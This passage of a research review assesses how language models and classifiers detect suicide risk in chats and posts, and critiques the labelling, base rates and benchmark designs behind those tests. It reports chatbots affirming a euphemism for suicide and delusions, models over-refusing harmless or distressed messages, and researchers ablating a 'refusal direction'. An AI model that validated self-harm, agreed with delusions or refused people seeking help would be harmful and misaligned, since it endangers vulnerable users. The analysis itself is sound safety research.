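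They gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini three different prompts. The balanced one asked the model to weigh the risks professionally. The sceptical one told it to assume no risk without good evidence, but also listed indirect warning signs. The ultra-sensitive one told it to choose "suicidal" whenever in doubt. They also fine-tuned BERT on other Reddit posts from the same two forums. The last column below is calculated from their reported recall and F1 scores and the fact that half of the Reddit test posts were harmless.

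| Classifier | Recall on Reddit posts | Recall on implicit texts | Harmless Reddit posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, balanced | 85% | 52% | 14% |
| GPT-5, sceptical | 90% | 56% | 15% |
| GPT-5, ultra-sensitive | 100% | 99% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini, balanced | 90% | 94% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini, sceptical | 93% | 98% | 7% |
| GPT-4o mini, ultra-sensitive | 100% | 98% | 54% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 97% | 88% | 2% |

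The best evidence in this table that implicit ideation is harder to detect comes from GPT-5 with the balanced prompt, which found 85% of suicidal Reddit posts but only 52% of implicit texts. With the same prompt, GPT-4o mini, a smaller and older model, did slightly better on the implicit texts than on the Reddit posts, so the wording alone can't explain GPT-5's lower detection rate.

GPT-5 could also find nearly all the implicit texts when prompted to, so it may otherwise miss them partly because its threshold for flagging posts is too high. But lowering it this far would make GPT-5 useless as a filter, because it also flagged about four in five harmless posts.

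The two collections differ in more than wording, so BERT's drop from 97% to 88% may have other causes. People wrote the Reddit posts, while a language model wrote the implicit texts, which are about two and a half times as long on average. BERT was trained on Reddit posts, so text from any new source might have lowered its score. Song and colleagues also limited its input to 256 tokens, while the average implicit text has 420, so BERT never received the end of many of them.

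A bigger weakness is that DeepSuiMind has no harmless texts. Song and colleagues combined BERT with other classifiers in a two-stage system, in which BERT handles short, clear posts and passes the rest on for a vote. The system reached an F1 of 99.7% on DeepSuiMind, but a program that called every text suicidal would have scored 100%. On Reddit, the system wrongly flagged only 2% to 4% of harmless posts, depending on the version. But those posts came from a general forum for teenagers, and most of them are probably easy to tell apart from posts that express despair.

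We can't tell how much of GPT-5's drop is due to indirect wording without two more sets of texts. The first would be about people who are just as miserable but not suicidal, written by the same model at the same length. The second would restate each suicidal text explicitly, changing only the wording. Some of GPT-5's "misses" may even be defensible, because a careful reader might not find enough evidence of suicidal thoughts in those texts either.

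### Replies to indirect distress

Li and colleagues themselves used DeepSuiMind for a different purpose, to test how models reply to people in distress. They sent the texts as user messages to eight models, all now well out of date, and had GPT-4 judge the replies. A reply counted as suitable only if it didn't make negative feelings worse, went beyond general reassurance, and encouraged the person to seek help from other people without coming to depend on AI. The share of suitable replies ranged from 35.8% for Llama 3.1 70B to 85.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

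Li and colleagues conclude that models struggle to detect implicit suicidal ideation, but they measured the quality of the models' replies. A chatbot can recognise that someone may be suicidal and still answer with empty reassurance. It can also pass without recognising any suicide risk, by recommending a therapist to everyone who sounds sad. They also had no explicit texts for comparison, so Llama's score of 35.8% could mean that it is bad at recognising hints or bad at replying to anyone in distress.

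A second run suggests that failing to notice distress wasn't the models' only problem. The researchers added a note telling each model that the person had been expressing existential concerns and that it should respond carefully. If the models had only failed to notice the distress, the note should have improved their replies. The share of replies that scored badly enough to count as harmful fell for seven of the eight models, but the share of suitable replies also fell for six of them, and DeepSeek-R1's dropped from 61% to 34%. The models may have become more cautious without becoming more useful.

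*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) compares explicit and vague wording, which DeepSuiMind does not, although its subject is delusions. Each scenario had two versions, one in which the user spoke openly and one in which the user was vaguer. Chatbots offered far fewer safety interventions in the vague versions, with an average score of 1.55 compared with 2.89. They were also more likely to confirm the delusion and to help with something harmful. Because the scenarios were paired, differences in subject matter are less likely to explain the result than in the comparison between Reddit and DeepSuiMind. This is good evidence that vague wording makes chatbots respond less safely, but it is less clear whether they failed to notice the danger or noticed it and carried on regardless.

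Findings in the wider literature on chatbots and suicide are mostly similar. Zuromski and colleagues conclude that chatbots do well with direct statements and considerably worse when people hint, speak ambiguously or reveal their distress gradually. In one study they review, a fictional teenage girl told chatbots that she wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity", and 30% of the chatbots supported the idea. Zuromski and colleagues think these chatbots didn't recognise a euphemism for suicide. They may be right, but chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so a few may have understood the euphemism and supported the idea anyway.

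The review also describes the opposite mistake. Some chatbots refused to answer harmless questions that contain an alarming word, such as "What is suicide?" Similarly, explicit words in SuiChat-CN led models to flag harmless talk as risky. Models can therefore perform well on explicit wording partly by reacting to the word itself.

Most of the studies in the review used short prompts written by researchers, which the chatbot answered only once. These prompts are easy to score, but they may be clearer or stranger than what a frightened person would write. The review also combines tests done years apart, and chatbots have become much better at handling direct statements from simulated teenagers. So a chatbot's failure to respond well to hints in an older test is weak evidence of how a chatbot would respond today.

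*VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large test and covers five models, including GPT 5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers assembled 10,003 messages, mainly from public posts in Singapore, and used 2,001 of them for the test. The messages express distress through local slang, hints and other indirect wording, though some turn out to be harmless. The researchers used six automated profiles to determine what a good reply to each message should include. They had based each profile on how one peer supporter or clinician handled 30 cases. Three other language models then checked the five models' replies.

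These newer models provided support or validation 90.5% to 99.9% of the time when a profile called for it, but they asked a clarifying question only 60.0% to 82.5% of the time when a profile called for one. When a message is indirect, the question is arguably more important than the support, because the same words may come from someone having a bad week or someone planning suicide.

Tan and colleagues warn that their scores measure agreement with automated profiles and don't establish clinical safety. They didn't test explicit messages for comparison, so the models might ask too few questions about those too. Language models had also rewritten many of the posts as search queries, opening messages to a counselling chatbot or answers on an intake form. Two of the researchers checked a sample of these rewrites and judged that about 10% had changed how serious the distress was.

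## Who decides that a message shows risk

A classifier's score can fall because it misinterprets a message or because the message's label is wrong. Researchers use four kinds of label for suicide risk, and each measures something different.

| Label | What it records | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader's judgement | What one person concluded from the text | How that reader applies the definitions | Whether others would agree, or whether the writer is at risk |
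| A panel's agreement | The answer most readers gave | Whether the definitions produce repeatable answers | Whether the readers are right, since they can share a mistake |
| The writer's own report | Answers to an interview or questionnaire | What the writer was willing to say about their thoughts | Thoughts the writer hid, or what happens later |
| A later event | An attempt or death in official or medical records | That someone recorded the event | How the person felt when writing, or attempts nobody recorded |

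Indirect wording causes the most trouble when readers judge the messages, because they are usually outsiders. Someone who doesn't know a group's code may mistake a coded message for small talk, and a whole panel of outsiders may make the same mistake. Questionnaires avoid this problem because the writers answer for themselves.

### One reader's judgement

*Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) used 516 posts from a Reddit support forum, all labelled by one psychiatrist on a four-level scale. Two colleagues from the same hospital department independently relabelled 20 of them. Each pair of psychiatrists differed on two or three of the 20, and never by more than one level. This agreement is encouraging, but only one person labelled the other 496 posts.

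The same psychiatrist wrote the definitions and, before labelling began, the instructions for the language models. With these instructions, a model reached a macro-F1 of 0.562, compared with 0.395 for OpenAI's moderation tool, which platforms use to flag harmful content. Some of that gain may come from telling the model how this psychiatrist thinks. Krishnan and colleagues limit their claim to this psychiatrist's definitions and these posts. They also describe the label as a stand-in for how strong a response the post calls for, which is a more practical aim than describing the text.

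The definitions of risk levels can determine in advance how a hint is labelled. Krishnan and colleagues list saying goodbye among the signs of their highest level, "Attempt". In *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025), a computer science lecturer or professor and four undergraduates labelled 2,499 posts. The scheme they used, like the IEEE BigData Cup's, gives the lowest level to any post that doesn't explicitly mention suicide. The same veiled goodbye could therefore get the highest label under Krishnan and colleagues' definitions and the lowest under this scheme.

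Other teams exclude hints less strictly. The annotators for *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a collection of texts about mental health crises, avoided assigning a label unless the signs were clear. The two annotators for *Suicidal Comment Tree Dataset* (2025) couldn't tell whether "this day" in one post meant a suicide or some other bad event, so they marked the case as inconsistent. Both are reasonable ways to keep labels reliable, but they make a collection less useful for testing whether a model understands hints.

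Annotators may also need to find specific words that support their rating. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (2026) reports that in the IEEE BigData Cup, where entrants had to quote evidence, the annotators first chose a risk level and then marked the words that supported it. All 1,024 posts above the lowest level have marked words, while 588 of the 611 posts at the lowest level have none. This procedure is poorly suited to a post that worried an annotator as a whole, without any one phrase standing out.

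### Experts, crowds and agreement

*Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (Shing, Nair and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known comparison of expert and lay labels. Four specialists in suicide risk read posts by 245 Reddit users and rated each person's risk as none, low, moderate or severe. Their agreement with one another was 0.812 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Agreement among paid workers recruited online, who rated these users and several hundred others, was 0.554.

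The crowd's combined rating matched the experts' for 123 of the 245 users, was higher for 84, and was lower for 38. The crowd rated 51 of the 115 moderate-risk users as severe, but put 10 of the 44 severe-risk users at a lower level. Shing and colleagues prefer false alarms to missed risk when a person will review each case, though this depends on having enough reviewers.

Even specialists' ratings varied with their instructions. Two of the four received a detailed list of risk factors, and they agreed with each other more (0.837) than the two who relied on their training (0.768). Of the 58 users the first pair rated low risk, the second pair rated 37 moderate or severe. A severe rating meant the specialist believed the person was at high risk of attempting suicide in the near future. Nobody checked whether the users later did so, so the overall agreement of 0.812 shows only that specialists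 make similar forecasts, which may or may not be accurate.

The distinction between expert and crowd labels can disappear when others reuse the data. In *Analyzing Suicide Risk From Linguistic Features in Social Media*, Lao, Lane and Suominen (2022) trained classifiers on both kinds together. Crowd workers had labelled 621 of the 866 users, or 72%, so the classifiers learned mostly from the less reliable group's labels.

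Annotators can also reach high agreement by discussing their labels. Two annotators for *Reading Between the Signs* (2025), a study of teenagers' posts, labelled 100 posts separately and reached a kappa of 0.66. They then discussed every disagreement and reached 1.00. The first figure is the better guide to how a new reader would label the posts, because the second was measured after the annotators had settled their differences, perhaps by one persuading the other.

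Researchers often check agreement between annotators on only part of a collection. *RSD-15K* (2025) measured it on 4,384 posts, about 30% of the total. Three annotators labelled the other 10,229 separately, apparently with one reader per post.

### The students who labelled SuiChat-CN

Wang and colleagues trained three graduate students in psychology to label their chat segments. The students first labelled 300 segments independently. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.57 at first and rose to 0.73 over three rounds in which the team revised the guidelines. The students then labelled the rest in four batches. Kappa was between 0.84 and 0.88 in periodic reviews of a random 10%.

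These kappa scores can be converted to percentages by assuming that the six classes were as common in these samples as in the finished dataset. Two students labelling at random would then agree on about 24% of segments. On that basis, a kappa of 0.57 means that two students agreed on about 67% of segments, 0.73 means 79%, and 0.84 to 0.88 means 88% to 91%.

The rise in agreement probably reflects clearer rules, but it doesn't show that the students became better at recognising danger. A rule such as "count an ordinary insult as inducement" raises agreement because everyone can follow it, whether or not it makes sense. The students also had the same training and guidelines. If none of them knew a new code word, they would have agreed on the wrong label for a message that used it.

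Majority vote settled most disagreements. Wang and colleagues say they discarded segments on which the students reached no consensus, but they report 13,312 segments both before and after labelling, so either they discarded none or one of the numbers is wrong.

### Seventeen models take a vote

Language models can also influence labels that people assign. For *CRADLE Bench*, a psychologist re-examined 131 of the 600 test items because GPT and Claude had disagreed with the human labels. This catches careless mistakes, but not those that the annotators and the models both made, and they might both miss the same hint of suicide risk.

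Wang and colleagues went further and let models assign labels themselves. They gave 11,189 segments to 17 models, each of which chose one of the six classes. For each segment they calculated a consensus ratio:

ρ = votes for the most popular class / all usable votes

They accepted the winning class as a consensus label if ρ was at least two thirds. A model that refused, or whose reply the software couldn't read, didn't count on either side of the fraction. Suppose "ideation" is the most popular class for a segment:

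| Votes for ideation | Votes for other classes | No usable vote | ρ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 0 | 0.71 | Accepted |
| 11 | 6 | 0 | 0.65 | Excluded |
| 11 | 5 | 1 | 0.69 | Accepted |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 0.69 | Accepted |

Wang and colleagues describe the threshold as about 11 of 17 models, but the number of votes needed depends on how many models answer. When all 17 answer, 11 votes fall just short. If one of the other six fails to answer, 11 votes are enough. Nine can be enough if four models give no answer, which is realistic because four of the 17 failed to answer more than 30% of the time. On average, fewer than 15 models gave a usable vote.

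The vote produced labels for 7,148 segments, or 63.9%. Fleiss' kappa across all 17 models and all segments was only 0.422, so two models would agree roughly 56% of the time. Even among the labeled segments, full agreement was rare for the serious classes. Every model that answered chose the same label for 18.2% of the segments labeled irrelevant but only 3.7% of those labeled as attempts.

The other 4,041 segments (36.1%) had no consensus, and Wang and colleagues excluded them from training and testing. They describe these as the most ambiguous cases, such as ideation that might be a plan, or sarcastic abuse that might be real encouragement, though a moderator can't exclude such messages. Nobody has tested the models on the excluded segments, but it would be surprising if they did as well on them as on the accepted ones. If a classifier were right on 75% of the accepted segments and an assumed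 50% of the excluded ones, its accuracy on all of them would be 66%, while the published figure would be 75%.

Wang and colleagues cite the excluded segments' much lower average ratio, 0.479, as evidence that the threshold works. But they excluded those segments because their ratios were low, so the average had to be lower. A useful check would compare the accepted labels with the judgement of people who know how these groups talk.

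The vote can fail on coded wording in two ways. If only some models interpret the code correctly, the votes split and the segment drops out. If most models misinterpret it, the majority may choose "irrelevant", and a model that interpreted the message correctly would lose a point.

### Voters, contestants and the missing answer key

Wang and colleagues also tested 11 of the 17 voting models. One of these, GLM-4-32B, had also selected the candidate words for the lexicon. In the test without examples, it ranked fourth of 44, just behind another voting model, QwenLong-L1-32B, and both scored higher than GPT-5.

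A model's own vote gave it very little advantage, because removing any single voter would change at most 0.6% of the labels. Similarities between voters matter more, since six have "Qwen" in their names and most of those six agreed with one another unusually often. A label needs 12 votes when every model answers, so those six alone could block any label. Wang and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic in concluding that the labels are unlikely to inherit one family's blind spots.

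This matters only if the experiments used the voted labels, and the paper is inconsistent about whether they did. The main text presents the students' labels as the dataset's labels, but the appendix on voting says the experiments used the 7,148 voted segments. The appendix also says the models' votes were needed to label more than people could by hand, although 11,189 is fewer than the 13,312 segments that people had supposedly already labelled.

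Another appendix suggests that some labels came from the students. It describes a balanced validation set of 4,619 segments, which the researchers used to compare explicit and indirect wording. If "balanced" means six classes of equal size, each needs about 770 segments. The voted set has only 307 for depression and 410 for attempts, while the full dataset has about 860 and 780, respectively. So at least some of the labels used there probably came from outside the voted set.

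So a score of 75 on SuiChat-CN could measure agreement with three psychology students, with a committee of language models, or with some mixture.

### When a model gives no label

Two of the voters, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, gave no usable label for about 65% of the segments. The labels they did give matched the consensus 85% and 87% of the time, respectively. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models give no label when they are uncertain.

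The other voters don't fit this explanation well. DeepSeek-V3 gave no label for 46% of segments and agreed with the consensus on only 64% of those it labeled, while Qwen3-32B labeled every segment and agreed on 88%. The records use a single code, −1, for refusals and for replies that the software couldn't read, so some of the missing labels may be formatting failures. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write out long reasoning before they answer, and some of their replies may have reached a length limit before giving a label.

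DeepSeek-R1's 85%, like its recall on attempts, excludes segments it did not answer. If it answered accepted segments as rarely as other segments, it would give the consensus label for about 30 of every 100 accepted segments, compared with 84 for GLM-4-32B, which always answered.

Safety training could explain some of the refusals. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied how eight models reply to people who disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Phi-4-mini refused or avoided engaging with 21% to 28% of the messages, depending on the dataset. The range was 10% to 19% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3% to 7% for GPT-4o mini. The other five models almost never refused or avoided engaging.

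To find out why, the researchers examined the lists of numbers that represent a text inside each model. They averaged these numbers separately for ordinary harmful requests and for harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages. This difference is called a "refusal direction", and a model is more likely to refuse a text that lies further along it. None of the requests concerned suicide or self-harm.

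This direction still predicted which disclosures the models would refuse. The researchers measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen refused message lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing would give 0.5. Phi-4-mini scored 0.73 to 0.90 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.88 to 0.93. Removing the direction from the models' calculations almost eliminated explicit refusals, while removing a random direction made little difference. These two models seem to refuse people in distress partly through the same mechanism that makes them refuse requests for help with a crime.

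Removing the mechanism raised the share of Phi-4-mini's replies with at least one fault from 45% to 71% in a set of Reddit posts chosen to include many refusals. Instructions written with clinicians worked much better, reducing both refusals and faults. Goel and colleagues used another language model to judge the replies, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is large.

They tested neither DeepSeek-R1 nor QwQ-32B, and replying to a person is a different task from labelling a conversation. But their results suggest that when a model gives no label, it may be refusing a message whose meaning is clear rather than being uncertain about it. Anyone using models as annotators should record refusals separately from unreadable replies and check whether they cluster in the most serious cases, because those cases would then be labelled by the fewest models.

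### Asking the people concerned

Readers can agree about a message and still be wrong about its writer. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) showed how serious such errors can be, though for schizophrenia rather than suicide. They trained three classifiers on Twitter users, each with a different substitute for a diagnosis, and a fourth on people whom clinicians had examined. They tested all four on other people with known diagnoses. The table gives each classifier's AUC, here the chance that it ranks a person with schizophrenia above one without.

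| Who counted as having schizophrenia in training | On similar data | On examined people |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of a support organisation's account | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| People who said they had a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| People whose statement clinicians judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Diagnosed patients | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The classifier that scored best on its own data did far worse than guessing on real patients. It had learned the vocabulary of people interested in mental health, such as "stigma" and "illness", and many followers of a mental health account are carers or professionals. The third row is more worrying for suicide research, because two clinicians agreed well on which statements looked genuine (kappa 0.81) and the resulting classifier was still no better than chance.

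The final test included only 20 patients and nine healthy people, so the exact values mean little. Nearly all the patients' posts came from Facebook, which may have put the three Twitter-trained classifiers at a disadvantage. Even so, Ernala and colleagues give a good reason to distrust a high score when the test data were labelled in the same way as the training data.

Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2020) used people's own answers as labels for suicide risk in *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual facebook posts*. They had 1,002 Facebook users fill in a questionnaire version of the Columbia scale and share up to a year of posts. Of these users, 361 reported at least a wish to be dead or suicidal thoughts. A neural network that used only the posts distinguished them from the others with an AUC of about 0.62. Given one person from each group, it would correctly tell which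 was which about 62% of the time.

A second network did better, at 0.70 to 0.75. During training it also learned to predict personality, loneliness, depression and other measures from the posts, but in the test it received only the posts. Both networks are old, and a 2026 model might find more. But some people with suicidal thoughts probably write nothing that shows it, so readers who label the posts will miss them. A model with 90% recall on those labels has therefore found 90% of the people whom readers noticed, not 90% of everyone at risk.

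Self-reports also have limits. Ophir and colleagues relied on paid volunteers, who may differ from other users, and some people conceal suicidal thoughts even from a clinician. A questionnaire about a person also doesn't show which of their messages expressed risk. A language model wrote the texts in DeepSuiMind, so they have no human author who could complete a questionnaire.

Newer work has tested how well outsiders recognise what a writer meant, using emotions instead of suicide risk. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 posts from 123 people, who labelled the emotions in each of their own posts using a list of 28 options, including "neutral". Six strangers and five language models then tried to choose the same labels. Three of the strangers matched the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed in at least two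 of these.

| Reader | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Strangers different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

All the scores are low, partly because having 28 options makes disagreement more likely. The models scored higher than the human readers because they found more of the authors' emotions, with about the same precision. For sadness and grief, the similar strangers did at least as well as the models. The difference between the two groups of strangers is small but statistically significant, which suggests that resembling the author helps.

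That matters for coded chat, where the most relevant similarity is probably group membership, which this study didn't test. People who have belonged to such a group could tell researchers what its codes mean and when its members are joking. They would also need protection, because the work would expose them again to conversations that may have harmed them.

### Using later events as labels

Someone also has to interpret a medical record to decide whether it shows a suicide attempt. Walsh, Ribeiro and Franklin (2017) found 5,167 adults whose hospital data contained a billing code for self-injury. When experts read the full records, they confirmed a suicide attempt for 3,250. Of the other 1,917 (37%), some had injured themselves by accident or without wanting to die, and others had records that didn't contain enough information to decide.

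A researcher using only the code would have counted all 5,167 as attempts. Missed attempts are harder to correct for, because people who attempted suicide and never sought treatment don't appear in hospital records. An event label can also count a good warning as a mistake. For example, a classifier might flag a member's message that she plans to end her life, but if a friend then persuades her to get help, no attempt follows.

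## What an alert is worth: rare cases, false alarms and late evidence

If hardly anyone in a chat writes about suicide, a classifier that is almost always right about harmless messages can still raise more false alerts than true ones.

Let b be the base rate, r the recall, and f the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags by mistake. Then

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

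If the base rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, the classifier will find only a tenth as many true cases but raise about as many false alerts, because nearly all the messages were already harmless.

### How rare the messages are in ordinary typing

Most datasets can't show how rare suicide-related language is in everyday conversation, because researchers collect them from places where people discuss suicide. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, by Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), comes much closer to showing this. Teenagers installed an app that recorded what they typed on their own phones, including messages, notes and web searches. Trained staff then read every entry by 22 of them, aged 13 to 18, and marked whether it had anything to do with suicide.

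The researchers found 749 such entries among 171,468, or 0.44%. This rate is low given that the teenagers were at raised risk and the researchers had chosen half of them for reporting the most severe suicidal thoughts in their group.

Bloom and colleagues compared a lexicon with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They had built the lexicon from older word lists, adding teenage slang and replacing ambiguous single words with longer phrases. They gave GPT-4o mini instructions and eight examples. Both had a recall of 0.86, but the lexicon's precision was 0.57 and the model's was 0.36. The lexicon had an advantage because they had refined it on 12,000 other entries from the same project. A stronger model might well outperform the lexicon.

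Judging by these figures, the lexicon wrongly flagged about 0.3% of harmless entries and GPT-4o mini about 0.7%. These rates are close, but in 100,000 entries they would produce about 285 false alerts from the lexicon and 670 from the model.

The recall of 0.86 also doesn't cover the most indirect messages. Staff used the surrounding entries to resolve ambiguities but never marked an entry as suicide-related from context alone. If the model failed to flag a polite goodbye with no plausible reference to suicide, that therefore didn't count as a miss.

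The researchers also tested the lexicon on 30 younger participants, aged 8 to 16, who were at lower risk. Only 34 of their 54,221 entries (0.06%) concerned suicide, and the lexicon's F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.40. The next table shows how much of such a fall the base rate alone can cause, by applying the lexicon's error rates among the older teenagers to 100,000 messages at each base rate.

| Base rate | Suicide-related messages | True alerts | False alerts (approx.) | Precision |
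|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 47,000 | 40,420 | 150 | 99.6% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 4,300 | 270 | 94% |
| 0.44% | 440 | 378 | 285 | 57% |
| 0.06% | 60 | 52 | 285 | 15% |

The same lexicon's alerts go from almost always right to wrong about six times out of seven. The last row is somewhat too pessimistic for the younger group, because precision of 15% would give an F1 of about 0.26, and the group's F1 of 0.40 requires precision of at least 25%. The lexicon must have raised fewer false alarms per harmless entry with the younger children, though most of its alerts were probably still false.

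One person can also set off many false alerts. The 208 participants in one of the study's two older groups typed an average of about 10,000 entries each. If the errors were spread evenly, a teenager who typed that much and never mentioned suicide would set off about 29 false alerts. A system that reported anyone with a single flagged message would soon report nearly everyone.

### Why benchmark precision doesn't carry over

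The first row of the table uses roughly the base rate of SuiChat-CN, where 47% of segments are high-risk, largely because Wang and colleagues drew them from groups about suicide. Precision on that benchmark is therefore a very poor guide to precision in a school's or a gaming community's chat.

GLM-5.1 wrongly gave a risk label to 8% of harmless segments. Suppose it classified 100,000 segments, of which 0.44% showed risk. Even if it found all 440, it would also raise about 8,000 false alerts, so only about 5% of its alerts would be correct. This is close to a worst case, because every harmless segment in SuiChat-CN contains a suspicious word and most ordinary conversation doesn't. But nobody has measured how much better the model would do on ordinary conversation.

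Other research on social media has the same weakness. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* (García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies whose models used psychological information such as signs of hopelessness or loneliness. It rated 13 of them at high risk of bias and found the risk unclear in the other five. One of the best results, an F1 of 0.99, came from a dataset in which about half of the texts were suicidal.

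A more realistic study in the review covered 142 Instagram users, 33 of whom reported current suicidal thoughts. The classifier flagged 52% of those 33 users and cleared 92% of the others, which gave a precision of 65%. If only 2% of users had suicidal thoughts, the same error rates would give a precision of about 12%.

### A correct flag is not yet a person in danger

In the typing study, a true alert means only that the entry was related to suicide. Bloom and colleagues had staff read all 8,247 entries that the lexicon flagged in the group of 208 to find out what the teenagers had meant. Staff judged 4,399 (53%) to be suicide-related and sorted these by whom they were about, what period they referred to and whether they were serious.

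Only an estimated 14.5% of the entries expressed authentic, current, first-person active ideation or behaviour, including requests for help with it. "Authentic" means only that staff didn't take the entry for a joke, not that they made a clinical judgement. Jokes and hyperbole made up 20.2%. The rest included passive thoughts of death, worries about friends, memories of earlier crises, searches for helplines, and mentions of films or public figures. Staff found about 5% of the entries unclear.

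Based on these figures, a reviewer reading 1,000 lexicon alerts would find about 530 that concerned suicide. In about 77 of those, a teenager would be seriously describing their own current, active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The 77 is approximate because 14.5% is an average across participants, who differed a great deal.

The researchers then checked which kinds of entry were associated with a history of active suicidal thoughts or suicidal behaviour. They compared 99 teenagers who had such a history with 41 who did not. All the teenagers in both groups had a psychiatric disorder. An odds ratio of 1 means that a kind of entry was equally common in both groups. Because all these entries are rare, a ratio of 3 means that a kind of entry was roughly three times as common among those with a history.

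| Kind of entry | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anything the lexicon flagged | 1.33 | 1.05 to 1.67 |
| Anything staff judged suicide-related | 1.93 | 1.28 to 2.94 |
| Authentic, current, first-person, active | 3.27 | 1.63 to 6.55 |
| Support for someone else at risk | 3.06 | 1.15 to 8.07 |
| Jokes and hyperbole | 0.98 | 0.59 to 1.64 |

Serious statements about oneself distinguished teenagers with a history from the others well, but jokes didn't distinguish them at all. That is a good reason not to count every "kms" as a warning. A joke isn't reassuring either, because teenagers with a history joked about suicide as often as the others. The interval is also wide enough to include a moderate difference in either direction.

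More surprisingly, messages trying to help a suicidal friend were about three times as common among teenagers with a history of their own. Such messages show no risk in themselves, and most labelling schemes would treat them as harmless. These teenagers may have more friends in similar trouble, or be quicker to notice it.

All these comparisons are retrospective. Only one of the 41 teenagers without a history wrote about suicidal behaviour of their own, compared with about 31% of those with one. But people who have attempted suicide have an attempt to write about, so the difference shows that what they type reflects the past, and we can't tell from it who will make an attempt next month.

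### What a second reading adds

One way to reduce false alerts is to search all entries with a lexicon, which takes little computation, and have a language model reread only the entries the lexicon flags. This raises the base rate of suicide-related entries in the model's input. In the typing study, about 0.44% of all entries were suicide-related, compared with more than half of the flagged ones. The flagged mixture is much closer to that of SuiChat-CN, so scores on that benchmark are most relevant to this second stage.

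Bloom and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini. They asked it to keep only authentic, current, first-person statements, and gave it three examples and up to 100 other entries that the teenager had typed within an hour before or after. The model kept 65% of the statements that met these criteria, but only 34% of the statements it kept met them, for an F1 of 0.45. It had trouble telling "missed the bus kms" from "thinking about kms".

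The second stage still saves a lot of reading. If the same rates applied to the 1,000 alerts above, the model would keep about 147 of them, including 50 of the 77 serious statements. A reviewer would have 85% fewer alerts to read but would miss another 27 serious statements. The value of this trade depends on whether anyone had time to read all 1,000.

The remaining alerts also had a stronger link with clinical history. The odds ratio rose from 1.33 to 2.70 in the first group, and from 1.35 to 2.38 in a second group of 192 teenagers. The researchers estimate the gain as a factor of 2.03 in the first group and 1.63 in the second. The link with current suicidal thoughts, measured by questionnaire, was clearly stronger only in the first group.

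The app recorded only what each teenager typed, so GPT-4o mini never received friends' replies. A group-chat system would have those replies, and reactions such as laughter or alarm helped the classifier that Qadir and colleagues tested on Instagram conversations.

### How much of the conversation has to arrive first

A live system must also decide before the conversation is over. Wang and colleagues tested eight models on the first 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of each segment, and on the whole segment. They used 600 segments, 100 from each class, and the usual 18 examples.

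The models labelled 47% to 59% of segments correctly when 30% was visible and 78% to 92% when everything was visible, an average gain of 31.3 points. The next table gives the range for the four models with full figures for each class.

| True class | Correct with 30% visible | Correct with all visible |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 91–97% | 88–94% |
| Depression | 32–44% | 77–87% |
| Ideation | 31–42% | 82–96% |
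| Plan or method | 66–77% | 90–99% |
| Attempt | 27–46% | 61–93% |
| Inducement | 52–67% | 82–92% |

Across eight models, early recognition of attempts ranged from 27% for Kimi-K2 to 52% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even with 90% of the text visible, the models recognised only 48% to 92% of attempts, though an attempt mislabelled as ideation or a plan would still raise an alarm. Wang and colleagues conclude that a detector with a fixed early trigger would systematically miss the most urgent cases. In their data, explicit signs of an attempt tended to appear after a long period of low mood.

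The models recognised at least 87% of irrelevant segments at every stage, but this doesn't show that a third of a conversation is enough to rule out risk, as the researchers conclude. An early "irrelevant" may only mean that no sign of risk has appeared yet. A model that gives this answer whenever it lacks evidence will get nearly all the irrelevant segments right, but it will also misjudge many people whose trouble hasn't come up. The table fits this explanation, since all four models did slightly worse on irrelevant segments once they had the whole conversation.

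The low early scores also need to be read with caution. Each segment extends in both directions from a flagged message, so the first 30% may end before the person at risk has written anything alarming, in which case no reader could recognise the attempt. The experiment therefore shows more about how late the evidence appears in these segments than about how quickly a model reacts to it. A system that starts from signal words would make its first decision at the flagged message rather than at the 30% mark, and it couldn't know what fraction of the conversation had passed.

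The choice of segments makes the accuracy figures too high. Wang and colleagues started with 1,200 segments that 24 models had already classified, and kept the 100 in each class that most models got right. Kimi-K2 scored 89% on this selection when it saw the whole conversation, compared with 73% in the main test. The researchers describe the results as an upper bound for real conversations. The 31.3-point gain from the early score to the final one is probably too large as well, because choosing segments that models could solve with the whole conversation raises the final score more than the early one.

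The experiment ignored the gaps between messages, so it is unknown how much time the missing 70% represents. The algorithm that built the segments normally ended each one at about an hour, so waiting for more evidence might often delay an alert by minutes. That delay may come at a bad time, since entries in the typing study were most likely to be flagged between midnight and 6 a.m.

### Does the language predict what happens next?

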